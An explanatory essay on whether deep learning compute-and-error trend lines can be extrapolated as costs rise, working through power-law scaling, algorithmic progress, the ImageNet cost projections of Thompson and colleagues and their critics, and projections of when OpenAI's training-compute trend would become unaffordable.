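# Whether past trends in deep learning can be extrapolated when rising costs change how researchers work

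## What does a trend line in deep learning hold fixed?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values called parameters. Researchers train a network by feeding it examples and adjusting the parameters slightly each time, until its outputs are close to the right answers. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a network. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

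*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training a language model takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of these run the model forwards, and four work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

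To measure the performance achieved with a given amount of compute, researchers test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. The classic benchmark for image recognition is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The error rate is the share of problems that the model gets wrong. Work on language models often uses a finer measure, the loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct next word. A compute-error trend is a line fitted to the compute and error of a number of models. Forecasters extend this line to models that nobody has built yet. Whether that is justified depends on what stayed the same across the models used to fit the line.

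### Power laws

Compute-error trends usually take the form of a power law:

compute = k × (1/error)^α

Here k is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(compute) = log(k) + α × log(1/error), a straight line with slope α. This is why the plots use logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten.

Suppose α is 9. Halving the error then takes 2^9 = 512 times the compute, so halving it twice, from 20% to 5%, takes 512^2 = 262,144 times the compute. A lab that multiplies its compute by ten only gets from 20% to about 15.5%. The effect of a small mistake in the exponent also grows the further the trend is extrapolated. If α were 10 instead of 9, the same two halvings would take four times as much compute.

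Papers on language models tend to write the exponent the other way up, with loss falling as compute rises to some small power. Kaplan and colleagues found a power of about 0.05. Turned over, that is an α of 20, so halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. (Halving the loss is a different thing from halving an error rate, so the 20 and the 9 are not comparable.)

No such line can stay straight forever. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model has some loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore writes the law as a fixed floor plus a power-law term, and only the loss above the floor follows a straight line. The same work treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data, but they noted that the line must bend before the loss reaches zero.

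### One recipe or many

Kaplan and colleagues based their trend line on models they trained themselves. They used Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, in sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, with nearly the same training procedure throughout. Changing the network's proportions by a factor of 40 at constant size changed the loss by only a few percent. The result is a within-model scaling law, which describes one kind of model at several sizes with the method deliberately held fixed. According to *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), researchers typically study scaling laws this way, keeping the architecture and training data constant. Such a law describes only the effect of more compute when nothing else changes.

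Even a careful training recipe contains choices that later turn out to be poor. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded from over 400 training runs that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The researchers tested this with Chinchilla, which had the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Because the compute was the same, the old trend line would not have predicted this improvement.

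A field-wide trend is a line through many published models, all tested on the same benchmark but built with different methods, which improved over time. The best-known example comes from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, who gathered their points from the research literature. A forecaster who extends such a line implicitly holds fixed the pace at which methods improve with each increase in compute.

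Suppose, for example, that halving the error with a frozen method takes 4,096 times the compute (an exponent of 12), and that while the field was halving its error, researchers found methods that need only an eighth of the compute to reach the same result. Compute across the published models will then rise by a factor of 4,096 / 8 = 512, and anyone who fits a line to them will report an exponent of 9. That exponent includes an eightfold improvement in methods per halving. The next halving will take 64 times the compute if researchers find a 64-fold improvement during it, and 4,096 times if they find none.

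### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

Effective compute combines two sources of improvement by multiplying physical compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference date. If a lab trains one model with 10^24 FLOP in 2020 and another with 10^25 FLOP in 2024, when its methods need only a quarter of the compute, its physical compute has grown 10-fold and its effective compute 40-fold, to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A lab still using the 2020 methods would need that much physical compute to match the newer model. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez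 and Brown (2020) estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold rise in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper.

The multiplication is only safe if a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which lowers the line without changing its slope. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic features of current language models fix the exponents, which set the slope, while data and design affect only the constants in front. Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, partly support this. When they removed several improvements made since 2017 from a modern Transformer, the slope barely changed. But the slope did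 change between the older LSTM design and the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A multiplier measured at one scale can therefore be well off at another. The historical data don't show how common such changes in slope are, since Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that versions of their statistical model with changing exponents fitted almost as well as the version they chose.

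### Two kinds of extrapolation

Forecasters extend these lines in two ways. In a fixed-target extrapolation, they choose a level of performance, such as 5% error, read off the compute it would take and convert that into money. This doesn't estimate when the target will be reached. Lu (2026) points out in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that a static scaling law gives the compute a target needs, but not how quickly that compute becomes available.

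In a calendar extrapolation, forecasters plot performance against the date and extend the line. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year and extended this trend three years, to October 2028. They called the forecast naive because it leaves out the drivers of the trend, including growth in compute.

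A change in how researchers work can make both kinds of trend line wrong at once, in opposite directions. Suppose a field's training compute grows fourfold a year and its methods improve threefold a year, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. The field wants to halve its error. With the method held fixed, the exponent is 9, so this takes 512 times today's effective compute. Then budgets freeze, and physical compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, say 1.5 times a year. That is close to the estimate in *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research group Epoch AI, that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023.

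| Scenario | Growth in physical compute per year | Gain from methods per year | Years until the error halves | Physical compute needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old trend continues | 4× | 3× | 2.5 | 32× today's |
| Budgets freeze, methods keep their pace | 1.5× | 3× | 4.1 | 5.4× today's |
| Budgets freeze, methods slow down too | 1.5× | 1.5× | 7.7 | 23× today's |

A forecaster with a fixed-method line expects the target to take 512 times today's compute. One with a field-wide line, fitted to the years of fast growth, expects 32 times. If budgets freeze and methods keep improving at the same pace, the field reaches the target with 5.4 times today's compute, and because chips have become cheaper by the same factor, it spends no more than it does today. Both compute forecasts are then far too high, while the calendar forecast of two and a half years is too short. Reaching the target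 takes more than four years, or nearly eight if work on methods also slows.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay the dates at which AI systems reach a given time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Assuming that compute limits research into methods, they calculate that a slowdown in line with OpenAI's spending projections would delay a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033.

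Trend lines plotted against calendar time can also predict too little progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that a line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### What a field can do when costs rise

Cost pressure is the incentive to change methods, targets or budgets when the next improvement becomes expensive. It builds quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, compute increases 512-fold in just under four years, and the last training run costs about 130 times as much as the first. Researchers then have four options.

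When costs rise, the field can spend more, which is largely what happened after 2010. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, and most of that growth came from larger budgets. The old trends have a fair chance of continuing as long as funding keeps up, but this growth has a limit. The top labs have increased their compute faster than the world's total stock of AI chips has grown by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend much more on how fast the industry can make chips.

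Researchers can find cheaper methods. The technology news site Synced (2020) reported that Thompson expected rising costs to all but force them to. Lu goes further and argues that scaling can continue only if efficiency keeps improving. If efficiency improves faster than before, forecasts of the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance will be too high.

Rising costs can change what researchers aim for. Chinchilla's smaller size made it cheaper to run as well as better, and a developer with many users may care more about running costs than about getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. Researchers can also drop a benchmark once gaining another point on it costs too much. The old trend line may still correctly predict what that point would cost, but nobody tests the prediction.

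Research can also stop. In the 1960s, researchers already knew that neural networks with more layers might overcome the limits of simple ones, but according to Thompson and colleagues, much of the academic work ended because the computers of the time were too weak.

Whether a forecaster can reasonably extend past trends in deep learning depends largely on how researchers respond to the rising costs those trends imply. It matters which of the four options they choose, and whether they find cheaper methods faster when they badly need them. Forecasts that ignore this response predict costs that nobody will ever pay. But assuming that researchers will switch to new methods leads to forecasts of progress that may not arrive, because someone has to find those methods first, and the search may itself take compute.

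## What did the best-known cost extrapolation find, and what did it assume?

The best-known field-wide trend comes from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which exists in two versions. In 2020 Thompson and colleagues projected that training a model to a 5% error rate on ImageNet would cost about $100 billion, and in 2022 they lowered the projection to about $1 billion. They give such figures only to the nearest power of ten, but a hundredfold revision is still large. Some of it reflects real progress in image recognition, and some comes from fitting the trend line to a different set of models.

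### The theoretical minimum

Thompson and colleagues start from theory. In the best case, a model's typical prediction error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Cutting the error by a factor of k therefore takes at least k² times as many examples. Modern networks are also overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples. Noisy Student, the best ImageNet model when the 2020 version came out, had 480 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. If networks are to stay overparameterised as the data grow, the number of parameters has to grow in step, so it too must rise by a factor of k². Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples:

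compute ∝ k² × k² = k⁴

The scaling exponent should therefore be at least 4, and halving the error should take at least 2^4 = 16 times the compute.

Thompson and colleagues used a small simulation to show how much more data and compute flexible models need. They generated data in which only 10 of 1,000 candidate variables matter. A statistical model that includes only those 10 needs 15 observations to reach a given accuracy, while one that includes all 1,000 needs 1,500. Penalising the larger model for using unnecessary variables reduces this to 175 observations, but it saves much less compute, because the computer still has to estimate a thousand values. Deep learning is similar in that researchers don't know in advance which features of a photograph matter, so they use a network large enough to try many.

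Thompson and colleagues describe the bound as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It fits ImageNet only loosely, because it applies to errors that come in degrees, such as the distance between a predicted number and the true one, whereas a label on a photograph is either right or wrong. It also assumes that networks must stay overparameterised. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the gap between the bound's exponent of 4 and the much larger exponents in their data leaves room for better algorithms. They may be right, but the gap could also exist because the bound is far below anything achievable.

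### Fitting the line

The 2020 version reviewed 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and named-entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations in text). The 2022 version reviewed 1,527 papers and added several more areas. Most papers don't report how much compute they used, so the main ImageNet trend is based on only 51 models in the 2020 version and 80 in the 2022 version.

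Thompson and colleagues found an exponent of 9 in 2020, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. Across that interval, halving the error takes between 128 and about 15,000 times as much compute. Compute accounted for 43% of the variation in performance.

In 2022 Thompson and colleagues found an exponent of about 12, with an interval from 10.6 to 14.1, and compute accounted for 71% of the variation. The exponent is 12.1 in their regression table but 12.5 in the text, because there they rounded the slope to 0.08 first. They also fitted a line to the most efficient tenth of models at each level of compute and got 11.9, so the result does not depend on inefficient models.

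The exponent of 9 from 2020 is based on the operations in a single pass through the network, while the 12 from 2022 is based on the operations over the whole of training. A single-pass calculation in 2022, made for comparison with other studies, gave 12.2, so the exponent rose mainly because the sample had changed.

*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), an article for a general audience, compares two image-recognition models. AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in image recognition in 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. By 2018, NASNet-A had halved AlexNet's error rate using more than 1,000 times the compute. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase in compute. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, which costs more money.

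Thompson and colleagues based their cost projections on what they call hardware burden, rather than on any of these exponents. Hardware burden is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time. It is a cruder measure because it depends on how efficiently the software uses the chips, but papers outside image classification report it more often. By this measure, the ImageNet exponent was about 14 in 2020 and 10.8 in 2022.

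| ImageNet results | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent from network operations | 9 (51 models) | 12.1 (80 models) |
| Variation explained | 43% | 71% |
| Exponent from hardware burden | about 14 (13 models) | 10.8 (104 models) |
| Best error rate at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| 5% error, power law | 10^28 FLOP, $10^11 | 10^26 FLOP, $10^9 |
| 5% error, exponential | 10^36 FLOP, $10^19 | 10^30 FLOP, $10^14 |
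| 1% error, power law | 10^37 FLOP, $10^20 | 10^33 FLOP, $10^16 |
| 1% error, exponential | 10^129 FLOP, $10^112 | 10^92 FLOP, $10^75 |

### How much depends on the curve

The two projections in each version come from fitting different curves to the same points. On the power-law, or polynomial, curve, each halving of the error multiplies the compute by the same factor. On the exponential curve, each increase of one in 1/error does, and in the 2020 fit that factor is about 14. Going from 11.5% to 5% error raises 1/error from 8.7 to 20, which multiplies the compute by about 10^13. Going from 5% to 1% raises it from 20 to 100, which multiplies the compute by more than 10^90.

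The data behind the 2020 projections did not show whether a power law or an exponential was the right curve. Across the 13 ImageNet models, the power law explained 45% of the variation and the exponential 48%. The two curves differ by a factor of 100 million at 5% error and by 92 orders of magnitude at 1%. Thompson and colleagues reported both projections and treated the power law as the more optimistic case.

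It is not the most optimistic curve in their own tables, though. In 2022 Thompson and colleagues also fitted a line on which every tenfold increase in network operations lowers the error rate by the same amount, 3.3 percentage points. It explained 62% of the variation, against 71% for the power law, and they did not use it for projections. Extended from 9% to 5%, it implies only about 16 times the compute. This line can't hold forever, because it reaches zero error at a finite amount of compute. But 5% is not far beyond the data, and for those four percentage points the 2022 version offers a choice between 16 times the compute, 567 times, and about a million times. (The 16 counts network operations and the other two use hardware burden, so the comparison is rough.)

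### Where the hundredfold drop came from

The power-law projections can be reconstructed from the required drop in error and the exponent. In the 2020 version, error had to fall from 11.5% to 5%, a factor of 2.3. With an exponent of 14, this takes 2.3^14, or about 116,000, times the compute, which matches the 10^5 in the text. In the 2022 version, error had to fall from 9% to 5%, a factor of 1.8, and the exponent was 10.8. This gives a multiple of about 570, against 567 in the text. Both versions start from roughly 10^23 FLOP, so the totals are about 10^28 and 10^26. The multiple fell about 200-fold between versions, but the tables show a hundredfold drop because they round to powers of ten. Cheaper chips do not appear to explain any of this drop, since both versions imply about $10^-17 per FLOP.

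The exponent and the starting error both changed. With the new exponent and the old starting error, the multiple is 2.3^10.8, or about 8,100, a 14-fold drop. Changing the starting error to 9% gives another 14-fold drop. This even split depends on the order of the changes. If the starting error changes first, it accounts for a 31-fold drop and the exponent for a further 6.6-fold drop.

The fall in the exponent is poor evidence of better methods. In 2020 Thompson and colleagues estimated it from 13 models, and their reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about 9 to nearly 40, which includes the new value of 10.8. The 104 models of 2022 are also weaker evidence than they look, because Thompson and colleagues had hardware figures for only 36 ImageNet models. They estimated hardware burden for the others from network operations, using the relationship between the two measures in the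 11 models that reported both.

The exponents for the other benchmarks changed just as much between the versions. The one for object detection dropped from around 50 to 16. The one for question answering rose from 7.7 to 10.5, though the later version also used a stricter score. Changes this large in two years look like effects of small samples. A projection based on the main exponents would hardly have changed, since 2.3^9 is about 1,800 and 1.8^12.1 is about 1,200.

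The change in the starting error is more informative. The record error fell from 11.5% with Noisy Student to 9% with CoCa, a larger Google model. If that progress had come only from moving further along the 2020 line, the total compute needed for 5% would have stayed at 10^28 FLOP. Getting from 11.5% to 9% on the 2020 line takes about 31 times the compute, but a 9% model on the 2022 line needs only about as much as an 11.5% model did on the 2020 line. Better methods would produce a gain like this, very roughly 30-fold, but the comparison doesn't measure their effect cleanly because the 2022 line runs through different models and most of its hardware figures are estimates.

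### Prediction or conditional projection?

In both versions, Thompson and colleagues wrote that they "do not anticipate that the computational requirements implied by the targets" in their projections "will be hit," because the costs would be prohibitive and a great deal of work was going into avoiding them. They offered the projections to show how much improvement would be needed. In 2022, for example, better hardware, better algorithms and anything else would together have to provide at least a 567-fold improvement before a 5% error rate became affordable.

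In the 2021 article, Thompson and colleagues said it would be unreasonable to assume that researchers will follow the trend over so many orders of magnitude. They expected researchers either to find more efficient methods or to abandon the problems, in which case progress would languish. But they thought the extrapolation worth making because it conveys the size of the challenge.

The cost figures therefore show what would follow if a certain condition held, without claiming that it will. The condition, as with any field-wide trend, is that methods keep improving at the old pace with each increase in compute. The trend line already includes ordinary algorithmic progress, which should not count again towards the factor of 567. Cheaper chips do count, because Thompson and colleagues convert compute into dollars at the prices of the day.

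They did predict that either rising costs would push researchers towards more efficient methods or progress would stall. This forecast has little content because it covers both success and failure. In their examples from 2021, people responded to high costs by doing less rather than by becoming more efficient. OpenAI found a mistake in its language model GPT-3 after training and left it in, because another training run would have cost too much. DeepMind's researchers did not try multiple designs for an important part of their StarCraft II system, for the same reason. A European supermarket chain gave up a deep learning system that had markedly improved its sales predictions.

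AIhub (2021), a website about AI research, published a discussion of the article among four academics. Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University called the argument "way too premature". He expected costs to fall as researchers learned to make networks smaller, and saw no sign of an AI winter, a period in which funding and interest collapse. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University thought the field was in a temporary age of brute force, because nobody yet understood why deep learning works and so nobody could remove the waste. He said he would be amazed if researchers were still spending that kind of money in ten years.

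Hanson and Dietterich disagreed with the article less than they thought. Like them, Thompson and colleagues had said they expected researchers to look for cheaper methods. Dietterich complained that the article dismissed special-purpose chips, but Thompson and colleagues had described those chips as widely used and expressed doubts only about more exotic hardware, such as optical and quantum computers. Dietterich agreed that adding compute was "definitely hitting diminishing returns", and admitted that none of the new theory yet showed how to manage with less compute.

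They differed in how confident they were that cheaper methods would arrive in time, and neither side had much evidence. Dietterich's ten-year forecast looks wrong so far if he meant total spending, since the cost of the largest training runs has multiplied, but it may still hold for the cost of a fixed result. Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University pointed out that a student with a better algorithm has to run a huge number of experiments to show that it is better. The search for cheaper methods is therefore itself expensive, a difficulty the others largely passed over.

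### The objection from controlled experiments

Soon after the 2020 version appeared, the pseudonymous writer Gwern complained that Thompson and colleagues had estimated how performance scales with compute from more or less random data points in published papers. Gwern said they had ignored what looked like the entire literature of controlled experiments on that question, in which researchers scale up a fixed architecture. The factual part of the complaint is fair, since the 2020 version's reference list includes neither the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues nor the earlier experiments on which that work built.

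The omission matters because published models differ in training data, date, and the skill and budget of their builders, as well as in compute. If labs with large budgets also have the best engineers, fitting a line through their models attributes gains from engineering to compute, and the exponent comes out too low. The exponent comes out too high if the largest models tend to be wasteful attempts to set records. Controlled experiments largely avoid these problems.

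In 2022 Thompson and colleagues added a section comparing their work with these studies. They replied first that a trend line fitted to models from across the field can capture innovation that a controlled experiment misses, because the experiment covers only the models its researchers choose to build.

They also replied that many such experiments measure the wrong thing. Performance can improve steeply with compute because a model gets much better as it grows, or because it gets much worse as it shrinks. They imagine an excellent model that becomes useless if its training run is one operation shorter. It would appear to scale very well, but nobody could use this to build a better model. They suspect that researchers make a milder form of this mistake when they start from a good model and test smaller versions of it.

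Their main example is NASNet, the family that includes NASNet-A. Its reported results imply an exponent of 5.3, far better than the field's 12 or so. If that held at larger sizes, a NASNet with as much compute as XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models, would reach an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record. No such NASNet had appeared, and Thompson and colleagues took this as a strong hint that larger NASNets do not keep improving at the rate the smaller ones did.

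The reply shows that a slope from one family of models can mislead a forecaster. The NASNet case is only suggestive, though, because Thompson and colleagues don't report that anyone had trained a NASNet of that size and found that it fell short of the forecast. The reply is also weak against experiments that scale upwards, such as those of Kaplan and colleagues, whose trend held up to their largest models. Thompson and colleagues accept that their own results broadly agree with the power law Kaplan and colleagues found.

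EfficientNet, another family of image models, is harder for them to explain. It was at or near the best performance for most levels of compute, so they don't attribute its exponent merely to poor performance when scaled down. That exponent was 12.3, against 12.2 for the field. They take the match as a sign that EfficientNet uses many of the field's important innovations. But a line that includes innovation should be clearly less steep than one for a single frozen design. Taken literally, a difference of 0.1 means that new methods reduced the compute needed for each halving of error by only about 7%. That is hard to reconcile with their regression that includes the year, which found that methods improved substantially. Either the field's line overstates the compute needed for progress or EfficientNet's line understates it, and their data don't show which.

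Gwern's objection therefore weakens the exponent more than the conditional projection. Thompson and colleagues needed the published record because they wanted to estimate the cost of progress when the whole field works as it has been working. But a forecaster who expects researchers to change their methods needs to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, which the published record doesn't allow. Controlled experiments can measure one of these two effects.

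### What happened to the ImageNet record

Thompson and colleagues also extrapolated ImageNet error over time. Their 2021 article extended the yearly record and projected 5% error by 2025. In 2024, Gabriel Manso, one of the study's four authors, told a conference that the trend now pointed to 5% in 2026 and 3% in 2029, according to Gill's (2024) summary in *CCC @ AAAS*. He added that the projection assumed nobody would do anything to avoid the costs, though people were of course trying.

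The record has barely improved, if at all, so the calendar extrapolation was far too optimistic. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, a ranking updated in May 2026, still lists CoCa first with 91.0% accuracy. That is a 9.0% error rate, the same as the 2022 version's starting point. The ranking covers only 22 models and may omit a better one, but it is unlikely to omit one with an error rate near 5%.

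The cost projection remains untested, though apparently not because the field ran out of money. The 2022 projection for 5% error on ImageNet was about $1 billion. According to Gill, Manso told the same audience that the cost of training a leading generative model had started at about $40,000 five years earlier and was quickly heading for tens of billions of dollars. Developers were willing to spend that kind of money, but on models that could write and converse rather than on slightly more accurate image classification.

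Another good reason not to pursue the last few points of accuracy on ImageNet is that some of its labels are wrong and others are debatable. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, points out that even the best evaluation is only as good as its labels, and that ImageNet's limitations are well documented. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested models on both the standard version and one with corrected labels.

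*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) covers 962 models and examines two further problems. Some classes overlap, so two different labels can both be right. Many photographs also show several objects while the standard score accepts only one, so the study uses a score that allows more than one correct label. ImageNet-A, a harder test, uses 200 of the 1,000 classes, chosen specifically to avoid overlap and ambiguity. Many models with less than 80% accuracy on ImageNet got almost nothing right on ImageNet-A, while accuracy on ImageNet-A rose quickly among models above 80%, so a difference of a few points on ImageNet can correspond to a large difference in ability.

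Label errors also affect the extrapolation. Suppose, for illustration, that wrong labels account for 3 percentage points of error, whatever the model does. Going from 9% to 5% error then means cutting the avoidable part from 6 points to 2, a factor of 3 instead of 1.8. With an exponent of 10.8, that takes about 140,000 times the compute instead of 570 times. This overstates the difference, since a line fitted to avoidable error alone would have a lower exponent. But a power law fitted to raw error rates has no floor, so it becomes less reliable as the target approaches the true floor.

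Researchers still use ImageNet, though many now use it for a different purpose. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes it as still the primary benchmark for advances in computer vision. Codesota (2026) calls the accuracy score "a saturated ceiling metric" and advises developers to choose models by robustness, speed and fit with their hardware.

Papers often present new designs whose accuracy is well below the record. *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026) presents a family of image models whose tiny and small versions reach 81.3% and 83.9% accuracy, and compares them with rivals partly by size and the amount of computation they need. Their error rates of 16% to 19% would not have been a record even in 2020. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) reports 72.47% accuracy for a new kind of network. The paper aims to show that the network solves the task in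 an unusual way, and explicitly does not claim a record, which would have taken a great deal of tuning.

In 2021 Thompson and colleagues expected researchers to find cheaper methods or abandon the problem. Many researchers instead kept working on ImageNet but changed their goal from the lowest possible error to a good result from a small model. A forecaster who tracked only the record for lowest error would see four years without progress and miss most of what researchers were now trying to improve.

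## What happened when the growth of training compute became too expensive to continue?

Nobody tested the ImageNet cost projection, because nobody tried to reach the target. A trend in compute offers a more direct test, since every point on it is a training run that somebody paid for. The best-known such trend comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Over the next four years, several researchers estimated when this growth would become unaffordable. Growth slowed long before it became unaffordable, and spending on AI later rose far beyond what most of these researchers had thought likely.

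### A tenfold rise every year

OpenAI measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or a little under 10^20 FLOP. Training AlexNet took about 0.006 petaFLOPS-days in 2012. Training AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system DeepMind presented in 2017, took about 1,900, roughly 300,000 times as much. If compute had doubled every two years, the pace usually called Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

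Better chips explain part of the rise in training compute. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit the growth eventually, but thought the growth could continue for several more years. It reasoned that the hardware used for the largest training runs had cost less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI also warned that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last.

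### Two early readings

In July 2018, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford the trend. Compute was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. (Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts recorded as OpenAI's original figure.)

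Carey then set a spending ceiling of $20 billion for private companies, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP), roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Companies would reach their ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government would reach its own in 5 to 6. New hardware that made compute another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so Carey estimated that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. Carey's formula contains an error, a confusion of years per tenfold rise with tenfold rises per year, that makes the ceiling dates three to six months too late.

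Carey stressed that these were upper bounds, so the trend could end sooner. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a congressional committee that he expected it to continue for another five years with existing hardware technology, which Carey called a bold prediction.

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued that OpenAI's data could be a sign that very capable systems would arrive later than people had thought, though many had taken it as a sign that they would arrive sooner. Suppose an observer believes that compute grew tenfold over some period, and then learns that it grew a thousandfold. The progress made in that period hasn't changed, so each tenfold increase produced only a third as much progress as the observer had assumed. Growth that fast will also run into financial and physical limits sooner. If compute was the main driver of progress, people should expect progress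 to slow down soon, and should expect to be underwhelmed by how far the field has come by then.

Garfinkel pointed out that people usually read such data pessimistically in other fields. Spending on drug research, for instance, has grown exponentially while the output of new drugs has stayed steady, and the industry treats this as a problem. He saw one way to defend the optimistic reading. If AI systems could do much of what people do once they had roughly as much compute as a human brain, faster growth in compute would bring that point closer. But he thought it very difficult to make every step of that argument convincing.

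*On AI and Compute*, an essay from March 2019, replied that Garfinkel's argument assumes people can measure progress accurately. If they can't, the surprise about compute might mean that AI systems were already more capable than they seemed. This is a fair objection to the first half of the argument, but it doesn't address the second half, and the essay agreed that the growth could not last. It assumed that companies would be reluctant to take money from other research to pay for AI. A footnote added that this assumption would be wrong if companies kept raising their total research budgets, as Amazon and Google were already doing.

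### Had the trend already ended?

In 2021, Alex Lyzhov argued that the trend in training compute had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. He counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. According to the summary of his argument in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

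Less than a year later, Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote in *AI and Compute*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the 3.4-month doubling in training compute had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3.

Both statements can be true because Lyzhov compared GPT-3 with the previous record, while Lohn and Musser compared it with a line fitted through all the points. AlphaGo Zero, which came earlier, was far above that line. Lohn and Musser put the line at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days when GPT-3 came out in May 2020. At one doubling per 3.4 months, the line would have been at only about 35 petaFLOPS-days in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero took more than 50 times that amount. The record hardly moved after that, so the line reached it about 20 months later and then passed it. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, which put it eight months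 behind the line, a small gap on a logarithmic chart that covers a decade of growth.

Lyzhov's comparison is a better guide to how the largest budgets were changing, though it depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, an unusual system that used most of its compute to simulate games of Go. A fitted line can stay close to the data for a year or two after growth has slowed, especially if the last points used to fit it were exceptionally high.

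Lohn and Musser wrote that a slowdown might already have begun. Nvidia had estimated that training a model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 petaFLOPS-days. Even if such a model had come out in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend line. Lohn and Musser therefore disagreed with Lyzhov less than their phrase about GPT-3 suggests.

### A training run that costs more than US GDP

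Lohn and Musser based their cost projection on the price of renting Google's AI chips. One chip running at full speed took about 57 hours to perform one petaFLOPS-day of computation, at a cost of about $450. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million. By the end of 2021 the trend line had reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days, so training a model on the line would have cost more than $450 million.

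If the price of compute stays the same, this cost doubles every 3.4 months. It would pass $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility (a US fusion laboratory), in October 2022, and $13.25 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, in May 2023. By June 2026, a single training run would cost more than the whole US economy produces in a year. A GDP of about $26 trillion is some 58,000 times $450 million, which takes just under 16 doublings, or 54 months.

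Cheaper chips delay the crossing only slightly. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, the crossing moves from June 2026 to May 2027. If it doubles every four years, the delay is five months. The delays are short because compute on the trend line doubles seven times in two years, and even the faster fall in price cancels only one of those doublings.

The price of $450 was deliberately low because it was based on chips running at full speed all the time, which real chips don't do. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was a more accurate figure for GPT-3, and using it would make every date about five months earlier. The growth is so fast that even large errors in the inputs hardly change the result, so the argument that the trend had to break is very strong.

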